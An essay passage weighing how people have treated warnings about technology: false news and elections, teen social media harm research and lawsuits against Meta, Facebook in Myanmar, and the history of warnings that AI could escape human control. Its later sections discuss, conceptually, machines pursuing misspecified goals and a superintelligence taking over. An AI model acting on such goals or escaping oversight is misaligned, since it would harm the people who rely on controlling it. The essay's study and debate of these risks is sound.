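Several groups of researchers later tried to measure how much false news people saw. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election*, tracked the web browsing of about 2,500 Americans in the weeks around the vote. About 44% visited at least one untrustworthy site, often through Facebook. But these sites accounted for only about 6% of the news articles people read, and a small group with very conservative reading habits made most of the visits. This fits a guess Kokalitcheva (2016) made within days of the election, in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Fake News on Facebook Affecting the Election*, that fake articles mostly confirmed what their readers already believed.

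Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, came closer to measuring an effect on votes. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users, collected the posts in their feeds, and checked whether users with posts from Russian accounts in their feeds were more likely to switch from Clinton to Trump between April and November 2016.

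The Russian posts reached few of the people they might have persuaded. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between the posts and people's votes. Their best estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval that ran from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

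That is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have decided this election. Clinton would have won with Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where Trump's widest margin was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. Each person who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of about 0.39 points, half the top of the interval, would have been enough.

However, only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the posts affected nobody else, a shift of 0.78 points among Twitter users is a shift of only about 0.16 points among all adults, which is too small to change the result. So Russian posts on Twitter probably didn't decide the election, as long as the people who saw them didn't differ from other users in some way that hid an effect. (The study was observational, so this is possible.)

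An effect from Facebook is harder to rule out. Facebook had roughly 3.5 times as many American users as Twitter, so the same 0.78-point shift among them would come to about 0.57 points among all adults, which is more than enough. Nobody has shown that such a shift happened, but the Twitter study can't exclude it. Eady and colleagues say that their results cover only Twitter posts, not other platforms or the hacking of politicians' emails.

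*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports an experiment on Facebook as a whole at the next election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Quitting may have made people slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but the difference didn't meet the researchers' preset threshold for significance. Quitting had almost no effect on turnout or on how much people disliked the other party. These results may not apply to the earlier election, and they don't isolate the effect of false news, because people who quit Facebook lose true news too.

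Zuckerberg's doubts about the outcome therefore look reasonable, and he could have expressed them in 2016 without calling anybody crazy. But he had no evidence for the claim that false news hadn't influenced the election at all.

### The moral panic reply

Adults worried about children's entertainment long before Facebook. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. The psychologist Amy Orben recounts this in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). As with coffee, an old false alarm doesn't show that a new one is false. But calling a worry a moral panic also implies that the harm is small, and researchers can try to measure how large it is.

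*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), by Orben and Andrew Przybylski, is the best-known attempt to measure this link. It used surveys of 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Such surveys contain dozens of questions about mood and technology, and a researcher who chooses freely among them can find almost any answer. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran tens of thousands of reasonable analyses and looked at the typical result. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

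To show how small this link was, they ran the same kind of analysis on other parts of teenagers' lives. Eating potatoes regularly was linked to lower well-being almost as strongly as technology use was, and wearing glasses was linked to it more strongly. The link for being bullied was about four times as strong as the one for technology use.

The potato comparison is easy to turn into a joke about worried parents. The joke's argument would be that screens don't make teenagers miserable, because they are hardly more closely linked to misery than potatoes are, and nobody thinks potatoes make teenagers miserable. That works against anyone who offers the bare correlation as proof of harm, but it doesn't show that screens are harmless, because potatoes and screens could have similar correlations for completely different reasons. Perhaps children who eat a lot of potatoes are poorer, and perhaps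 some children's screens really do upset them.

An effect that accounts for 0.4% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.06, can also matter more than it seems to. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users and half are light, and that well-being follows a bell curve. The average heavy user then scores about 0.13 standard deviations lower than the average light user. If 15% of light users are depressed, about 18% of heavy users will be. In a country with 10 million heavy users, that is roughly 300,000 more depressed teenagers, but only if technology is the cause.

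In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blames smartphones and social media for a sharp rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers, especially girls, that began in the early 2010s. He and his colleagues object that Orben and Przybylski combined boys with girls and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.20, which accounts for 2% to 4% of the variation.

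Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and wrote that its main claim "is not supported by science". She said that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found only small ones or none. She argued that studies following the same children over time suggest that those who are already unhappy use social media more or differently, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did no harm. Odgers also feared that blaming social media would distract people from the real causes of the crisis.

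Haidt replied that his critics were overlooking many experiments, and that none of their other explanations accounts for teenagers' mental health getting worse in several countries at about the same time. The second point is weaker than the first, because many things changed at about the same time, including how countries screen for and record depression.

They also disagree about what to do while the evidence is uncertain. Haidt thinks keeping children under 16 off social media would do little harm even if he turned out to be wrong. His critics answer that some isolated teenagers, such as gay teenagers in hostile towns, find most of their support online. Calling the subject a moral panic doesn't help decide between these positions, because the harm from a mistake depends on facts about teenagers.

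### What happens when people quit

An experiment can separate Haidt's explanation from Odgers's because it assigns people at random to use the platform or not, regardless of how unhappy they are. Meta, then called Facebook, ran one code-named Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. Participants who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The documents became public because American school districts were suing Meta. The districts allege that Meta shut down the research instead of publishing it.

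Someone at the company attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*, one researcher privately disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy face. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, according to a report carried by MTV Lebanon. The districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

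The criticism about the media narrative is reasonable. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have read that Facebook makes people miserable, they may report feeling better because they expect to. Researchers can't use a placebo to rule this out. But the problem justified publishing the result with a warning or designing a better study, rather than ending the research.

Outside researchers did publish similar experiments, with the same weakness. Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. In 2025 the team behind the 2020 election experiment, which included Meta employees, reported that six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram, which Meta also owns, improved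 it by 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mostly from women under 25.

Other studies report far bigger improvements, but with weaker designs. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025), 295 people aged 18 to 24 cut down on social media for a week, and their depression scores fell by about a quarter. But they had chosen the detox, and there was no randomly assigned comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from expectation or from people recovering on their own.

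These experiments tested adults, while the objection is about children. They also had individuals leave while everyone else stayed, which may underestimate the benefit of leaving together. In a study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American university students said they would want $59, on average, to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would pay $28 for everyone at their university to leave, themselves included. If those answers are honest, many students use an app they wish didn't exist because they don't want to be the only one without it. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, should provide better evidence, since it applies to whole school classes at once.

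### Suspicion in both directions

In October 2026, more of Meta's internal documents became public. They showed that the company had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt, as reported in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, Cailin O'Connor (2026), a philosopher of science at Irvine, listed other plans in the documents. According to O'Connor, Meta's lawyers were stopping the company's researchers from studying young people's mental health, and the researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that asked only about positive outcomes. O'Connor also wrote that Meta hoped to shape the questions in a review by the National Academies of Sciences. O'Connor was already a critic of the industry, and has co-written an analysis that found that at least half of the prominent social media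 research it examined had ties to technology companies that the researchers should have disclosed.

At the Los Angeles trial in 2026, Meta and Google argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. A lack of proof is weak evidence of safety if a company's lawyers have been deciding what its researchers can ask. Like ridicule, such legal control could leave misleadingly little research on a danger.

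The documents also led people to suspect scholars who disagree with Haidt. One Meta executive had hoped to "get Gellman to write a take-down piece", presumably meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman. *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) quotes Gelman as saying nobody at the company had ever contacted him about Haidt. Odgers published a similar denial after a British newspaper article about her. In Heer's view, the article made her criticism look suspicious without claiming Meta had paid her. Heer couldn't find any direct reference to her in the notes.

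The researcher danah boyd complained that people often accuse scholars of being "corporate shills" when their findings are politically inconvenient. *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (boyd, 2026) describes a review of research on online dangers to children that boyd oversaw as a graduate student. The review didn't support the politicians' main fear, that paedophiles were finding teenagers through social media sites. Richard Blumenthal, then a state attorney general, told boyd to find different data.

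Meta's plan is a reason to ask who paid for a study, but it is not a reason to reject Odgers's argument, which rests on published research that anyone can read. The plan also does not show that Haidt is right, because a company would want to discredit an influential critic whether or not his claims were true.

### What the juries decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used their platforms compulsively since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the $6 million total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

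Under American law, technology companies aren't responsible for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked the design of the platforms, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically, and jurors were told to ignore the content she had seen. The companies pointed to abuse in her home and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But her lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that social media was the only or main cause (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*).

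A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe children were on its platforms, including from sexual predators. This was a different question, since a company can mislead people about a danger whether or not the danger affects most users. In August a judge ordered Meta to put another $567 million towards young people's mental health, in response to the state's claim that the platforms were a public nuisance (Lopez, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, 2026). The judge compared the platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

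The Los Angeles jury and the sceptics could both be right, because the jury ruled on one person, while Orben, Haidt and Odgers disagree about millions. The average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook could mean that everybody felt very slightly better. It could also mean that 6 people in every 100 improved by a full standard deviation, which is a big change, and the other 94 felt no different. If harm to teenagers is concentrated like this, a jury could correctly find that Instagram had badly hurt one young woman, and a researcher could correctly report that its average effect was tiny.

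Conversely, social media might harm nearly every teenager a little, and a jury could still rightly reject the claim of someone whose depression came from her home life. Lawyers also look for clients who used the platforms heavily and suffered badly, so even a long series of verdicts would reveal little about the average user.

Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". But one of a problem's many causes can still matter a great deal. The trial judge refused to order a new trial, and Meta filed an appeal in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). YouTube followed within a week (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

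No other young person's case had reached a verdict by early November 2026. The next two plaintiffs chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and so did the first school district, which settled with every company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers with depression and eating disorders, began in late October. It ended within days when Snap, the last defendant left, settled as well (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). In August Meta had also agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion and to add protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). (A $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October was for misleading users about privacy and hate speech,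 and has nothing to do with children's health.)

Settling so many cases isn't necessarily an admission of harm, because it can save money even for companies that expect to win most of them. About 2,000 related lawsuits were pending at the time of the March verdict. If each could cost the companies $6 million, losing them all would cost $12 billion. Companies that expected to win three cases out of four would still save money by settling them all for less than $3 billion, before counting legal fees or the damage from embarrassing documents. The settlements show that the companies took the risk of losing seriously, although they hadn't taken the objection as seriously when parents raised it. They don't show how many children the platforms have harmed.

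### Myanmar

Facebook's worst failure to act on a warning was in Myanmar, and nobody seems to have recorded any mockery of the people who raised the alarm. For many people there, Facebook was more or less the whole internet, and users spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The journalist Aela Callan raised the problem with a senior Facebook executive in 2013. In 2014 a false rumour on Facebook that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman helped to set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, warned in a talk at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

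The warning to Facebook about Myanmar was simple enough to sound naive. People were using the site to stir up violence, and hardly anyone at the company could read what they wrote. Steve Stecklow, in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese, though the company had millions of users in the country.

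In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective", but they also called for an examination of how far hateful posts had led to real violence. They were right to be cautious, because the army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook existed and might have attacked them anyway.

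Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had been too slow to respond to people in Myanmar who raised concerns. Its staff had met the critics and listened politely. Madden and the other critics needed Facebook to hire people who could read Burmese. It planned to have 100 of them by the end of 2018, more than a year after most of the refugees had fled.

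## Warnings about AI, from the Mars comparison to 2026

Facebook's critics in Myanmar could point to hateful posts that anyone who knew Burmese could read. People who warn that machines smarter than us may escape our control have had much less to point to, because for most of the past 66 years nobody was close to building such machines. The shortage of evidence made the warning easy to laugh at but hard to refute.

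### 1960: Wiener's genie

Norbert Wiener, whom Freethink counted as a false prophet, gave a warning that doesn't depend on machines being smarter than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he argued that a machine can act so fast that its owners don't understand what it is doing until it has finished. They might be able to stop it, but they wouldn't know in time that they should. He concluded that they had better be sure the goal they give it is the one they really want.

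Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program to produce as much as possible. The owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsold bottles, before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also thought that armies would use learning machines to fight nuclear wars. Such a machine would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points and destroy the country.

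Wiener complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" these dangers because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His counterexample was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

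Samuel used the genie to mock Wiener, who had retold several stories about magic wishes. The wishes in those stories go wrong because magic takes people literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Samuel implied that machines have no will of their own and that Wiener's fear depended on their having one, but the second claim was wrong. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even support Wiener's case. If a factory's only goal is to make bottles, buying up all the glass in the country could follow from that goal by the programmer's own rules, though the programmer never wanted it.

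Four years later, Samuel gave Fortune magazine a better argument. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he held that people can't instruct a machine in how to be intelligent until they understand intelligence better than they need to in order to be intelligent themselves. Their control would therefore grow with the machine's abilities. This is a proper rebuttal, and it was plausible when programmers wrote every rule by hand, but it doesn't fit modern AI. Developers now train a system by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they can make it more capable without understanding how it works. Wiener had expected something like this, and wrote that such programming would leave designers without an effective understanding of how the machine reached its conclusions.

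Samuel also told Fortune that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. But the enthusiasts of the time were no better at forecasting. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by it with three years left. A computer first beat the world champion in a match 40 years after his prediction.

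Burck also discussed David Johnson and Arthur Kobler's warning that people might hand important decisions to computers. He called it one-sided but thought only fools would ignore it. He reasoned that people would probably heed the warning because somebody had given it. By that reasoning, no warning would ever be worth worrying about, yet managers launched Challenger despite a warning.

Samuel kept up the argument for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, hadn't lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Computers had done a lot of good by 1981, but none was fast and capable enough, or in charge of enough, to test what Wiener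 feared. Samuel added that recent progress in computer chips would have made Wiener's obsession worse. He may have meant this as a criticism, but someone who fears capable machines should worry more as they become more capable.

It is hard to tell whether Samuel's refutation discouraged interest in the subject. According to Burck, newspaper columnists in 1964 worried mainly about unemployment. In 2009 a panel convened by the main professional association for AI was still sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Yampolskiy quotes its suggestion that scientists tell the public how unlikely the "radical outcomes" were. Ridicule may have contributed to this neglect, but a simpler explanation is that computers could do little.

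### 2015: overpopulation on Mars

The subject became better known in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk said that people working on AI were "summoning the demon". The Daily Dot responded by telling readers to get their "cursed amulets". In January 2015 Musk spoke at a private conference on AI in Puerto Rico. In *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, McMillan (2015) called this remarkable because such meetings had long been "the domain of obscure academics".

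Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that Mars might have a terrible population problem in a few hundred years, with people dying of pollution, but that nobody could do anything productive about it today.

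Without the Mars comparison, Ng's argument is that no realistic path leads from present AI to dangerous AI, so dangerous AI is probably very far off, and nobody can usefully work on a problem so distant. He was deferring the problem, because he accepted that it might be real one day. He also noted that translation programs trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime still translated worse than people, and concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

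A year later Ng repeated the joke at a conference, the day after a Google program had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go. He added that he had no objection to committees studying the question, as long as he didn't have to sit on one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). This position is much milder than the joke suggests.

Whether it is safe to wait depends less on how far off a danger is than on how much notice people will get. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 20 years of research, and a realistic path to dangerous AI becomes visible 10 years before the danger arrives. Researchers who wait to see that path before starting will finish 10 years too late, whether the danger is now 30 years away or 300. Overpopulation on Mars would give far more notice, since a colony could count its people every year and see the problem coming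 decades ahead.

However, starting early helps only if the early work is useful, and Ng said he didn't know how to do useful work yet. This is the strongest part of his argument. Yampolskiy answers it by pointing to the many papers on AI safety, including his own, but their existence doesn't show that they help. A better example is from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom were worried about this danger, trained a simulated robot by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. Companies later used the same method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. So useful work was possible two years after Ng's remark, although this method also made chatbots easier to sell and hasn't solved the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

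Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, was collecting replies to sceptics at the time. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015), he labelled each reply by the mistake or disagreement it dealt with. Of the 20 entries now on the list, seven are labelled "timelines" and six are labelled "malevolence confusion". His reply to Ng has both labels.

"Malevolence confusion" means thinking that the worry is about AI becoming evil. Neither Wiener's bottle factory nor the superintelligence in the usual argument for AI risk is evil. The part of Ng's joke about software that might "turn evil" was therefore aimed at a view that most of the people he was answering didn't hold. They were partly to blame, since Musk had talked about demons. A teacher of AI complained to Stephen Hawking, in a question that the Future of Life Institute reprinted, that the media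 presented Hawking's view as a belief in "evil AI", which was not what the open letter he had signed said.

The other side also used ridicule. "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a parody on Muehlhauser's list, mocks bad arguments against human-level AI by applying them to size. The implied argument is that any reasoning that would also prove no machine can be larger than a person must be flawed. That works against someone who says human-level AI is impossible in principle, but not against Ng, who only thought it was far away.

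Stuart Russell compared AI researchers who deny that they will ever succeed to a bus driver with all of humanity on board. The driver speeds toward a cliff and tells the passengers not to worry because the bus will run out of petrol first. The joke contains a good argument, which is that researchers trying to build human-level AI can't reasonably base their safety plan on failing. But Ng expected them to succeed eventually, though not for a few centuries, and people can reasonably put off preparing for a danger that distant.

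Yampolskiy collected about three dozen dismissive terms from sceptics. Some are only blunt criticism, such as "unrealistic" and "hype". Others insult people's minds or characters, such as "paranoid", which Samuel had nearly called Wiener, and "quasi-sociopathic". The list shows how varied the insults were, but not how often sceptics used them. Yampolskiy credits nine of the terms, including the harshest, to Cegłowski's comic talk.

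Yampolskiy himself treats sceptics harshly. He calls some of them "deniers", by analogy with people who deny climate change. The analogy is weak because climate scientists have measured warming, while he concedes that nobody can yet test a superintelligence. He says that several of Cegłowski's arguments are too weak to be worth describing. He also cites another researcher's proposals against misinformation as possible ways to reduce scepticism. One of them is to "create reputation costs". A similar threat to their reputations led scientists to avoid cold fusion. If this measure works, it will silence good objections to AI risk as well as bad ones.

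There was also pressure against work on AI risk. Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried about its possible effect on the field's funding. This supports the idea that people discouraged such work, but it is one report from an interested party, and the paper was published anyway.

### 2023: laughter at the White House

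On 29 March 2023, the press widely covered an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. The next day, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked about it at the White House. He quoted an expert from MIRI (Eliezer Yudkowsky) as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Then he asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

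People laughed, and so did she. She told him that his delivery was "quite something". He said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records several more bursts of laughter before she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. (Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, puts this on a Friday, but the transcript's date, 30 March, was a Thursday.)

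This exchange contained little argument. Doocy's understatement was funny, and some of the laughter was probably at that rather than at the idea of extinction. Jean-Pierre's jokes were about Doocy's manner. She also said the administration took the matter "very seriously" and told him five times that it had a "comprehensive process". The process she described was based on a document about safety and civil rights in AI. She gave no reason to think Yudkowsky was wrong, and no sign that anyone had checked whether he was.

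Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no new argument, but their signatures made the claim much harder to laugh off as something only cranks believed. The laughter in March evidently didn't keep the subject off the government's agenda for long, since in October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His successor cancelled the order in January 2025.

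Critics of the warnings made opposite complaints. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the pause letter by saying that it ignored harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Anyone could investigate these harms. The investor Marc Andreessen thought people were worrying too much about everything. In an essay published by his firm, a16z, he described the public conversation as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia" and said that every important new technology had set off a moral panic. Others made the same argument from false alarms using coffee as an example, and it would apply equally to the harms Gebru's group named.

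The blogger Montgomery (2023) also used Ng's joke against him in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, marvelling at what a difference "only seven years" of research had made. Montgomery's joke is fair if it means that AI had improved much faster than Ng expected, but wrong if it means that the dangerous kind of AI had arrived, because the chatbots of 2023 couldn't have taken over anything.

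### How much attention grew

The best evidence of what AI researchers thought comes from surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, who questioned people with papers at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Replies | Wanted more priority for AI safety research | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | 5% |
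| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 5% |

Support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points in the first six years, while the median estimate of the danger didn't change, so the typical researcher probably didn't become more frightened. Perhaps researchers came to think that the danger was closer, or that safety research had become good enough to deserve support. It may also have become less embarrassing to support it openly. Only about one in six of the people contacted replied, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

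ChatGPT can't explain that rise, because the 2022 survey finished a few months before ChatGPT was released. It may explain why the researchers' combined forecast changed in the next survey. In 2022 the forecast was an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* had described superintelligence as seeming "decades away" as recently as 2018.

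The number of AI safety papers also grew, roughly quadrupling between 2017 and 2022, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Its broad definition of AI safety includes much work unrelated to extinction, but even so, these papers made up only about 2% of all AI research. Some of the increase came from the growth of AI research as a whole.

Funding started from almost nothing. Musk gave $10 million for safety research after the Puerto Rico conference in 2015. By September 2026 the critic and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed that people who warn of extinction had received close to a billion dollars in total, possibly more. If he is right, that is about 4% of the $25.2 billion investors put into generative AI in one year.

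More capable systems are the most likely reason for most of this growth. They made the danger easier to imagine and gave researchers something to experiment on. But funding, popular books and famous signatories arrived over the same years, and nobody has separated their effects. Ridicule may have slowed the growth without stopping it, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have grown without the jokes.

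### 2026: Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He posted that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, replied that this was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. His post had 37.2 million views when Marcus reproduced it about a day later.

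Neither had offered a new argument. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, points out that Bostrom and others had been giving the same warning for years, and wonders why this time was different. He suggests it was a "final straw" after growing unease about how fast AI was advancing. If so, people were reacting to what they had seen AI do, and Coxon gave them an occasion to voice their unease.

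Some of Coxon's opponents attacked him personally. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, mentions lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and a claim, made without real evidence, that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defends him, noting that he had worked at the two leading companies for about three years and calling it absurd to describe him as entry-level. Ball, who also rejects the extinction story, calls Coxon "a junior researcher" and a foot soldier.

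Coxon spent three years among his colleagues, long enough to know what they believed, but his experience is little evidence of whether they are right. Marcus makes this distinction, and adds that technical experts at AI companies may not know much about how the rest of the world works.

His main objection is that nobody has explained convincingly how AI would kill everyone. Even a superintelligent machine trying to take over would have to find and kill billions of people in very different places, and he thinks people who predict this know nothing about war. He had reviewed the best-known attempt at an explanation, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and found that part of the book weak. The objection is serious with or without the phrase "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in his subtitle, but it applies only to extinction, not to a permanent loss of control.

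Marcus also blames the warnings for making AI companies richer, writing that investors "toss in billions more" every time someone screams that AI will kill us all. Warnings and investment may well have risen together, but investors also had products to evaluate.

Ball's case is mostly about who is speaking. He argues that AI companies have imposed the extinction story on the public by cultivating a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions are too brilliant for anyone else to judge. He says the real counter-argument is about this framing, not probabilities. This is a fair criticism of the press. When Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter said, "Wow. Oh my god," instead of asking how the figure was reached.

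AI companies didn't invent these warnings. Wiener was a professor at MIT in 1960 and had no AI product to sell. Refuting a claim about probability also requires discussing probability. The journalist Nolan handles this better in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*. When readers objected that people who warn about AI profit from it, he replied that this "doesn't particularly matter" to the question of what to fear. He had more reason than most to hold a grudge, since he says Anthropic stole his book to train its models.

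*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx two months after Coxon's resignation. Wennerberg asked why people who protest against data centres have so little to do with people who protest against extinction, and the audience laughed. The audience was small and self-selected, so the laughter shows only that the subject was still a joke among some critics of the industry.

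Wennerberg's explanation is that the people giving the warning sound too calm. He says Hubinger announced a 10% chance of extinction as if it were a "fun little factoid". In a long post full of qualifications in November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at perhaps 20% that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg says he would be out of his mind if he believed such a thing. Protesters who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates do behave as if they believe it, but he thinks they seem "a little bit mad".

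He is probably right about how people react. But if listeners find calm speakers insincere and frantic ones unhinged, no one can give the warning and be believed. Doctors deliver terrible news calmly every day without their patients concluding that the scan was wrong.

### The people who expected AI to stall

By late 2026, mocking AI was becoming riskier than mocking warnings about it. The historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, admits that he used to laugh at the wrong people. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of AI, he thought, "what a waste of talent". In 2024 he joined people online in laughing at ChatGPT because it couldn't count the r's in "strawberry".

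Counting letters is unusually hard for a chatbot compared with other tasks, because its software first converts text into numbered chunks, each of which can stand for several letters. The strawberry joke implies that a system that can't count letters can't be very intelligent. The weakness was real, but it was little evidence of what else the system could do, and later models count the r's correctly.

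Bregman now mocks the people he used to agree with. His main target is Ed Zitron, a commentator who in 2024 called generative AI "a dead-end technology that has peaked". The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found only one was right. Bregman writes that Zitron "did worse than a chimp", a reference to a famous remark about pundits and dart-throwing chimpanzees.

Zitron's 25 wrong answers out of 26 are good evidence that he was badly wrong about one important thing, AI's progress. His predictions probably weren't independent. If AI had peaked, its users, sales and abilities would all have disappointed, so a single mistake about progress could have produced most of the wrong answers. Someone who answered 26 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get one or none right about once in 2.5 million attempts, but that calculation assumes the answers are independent.

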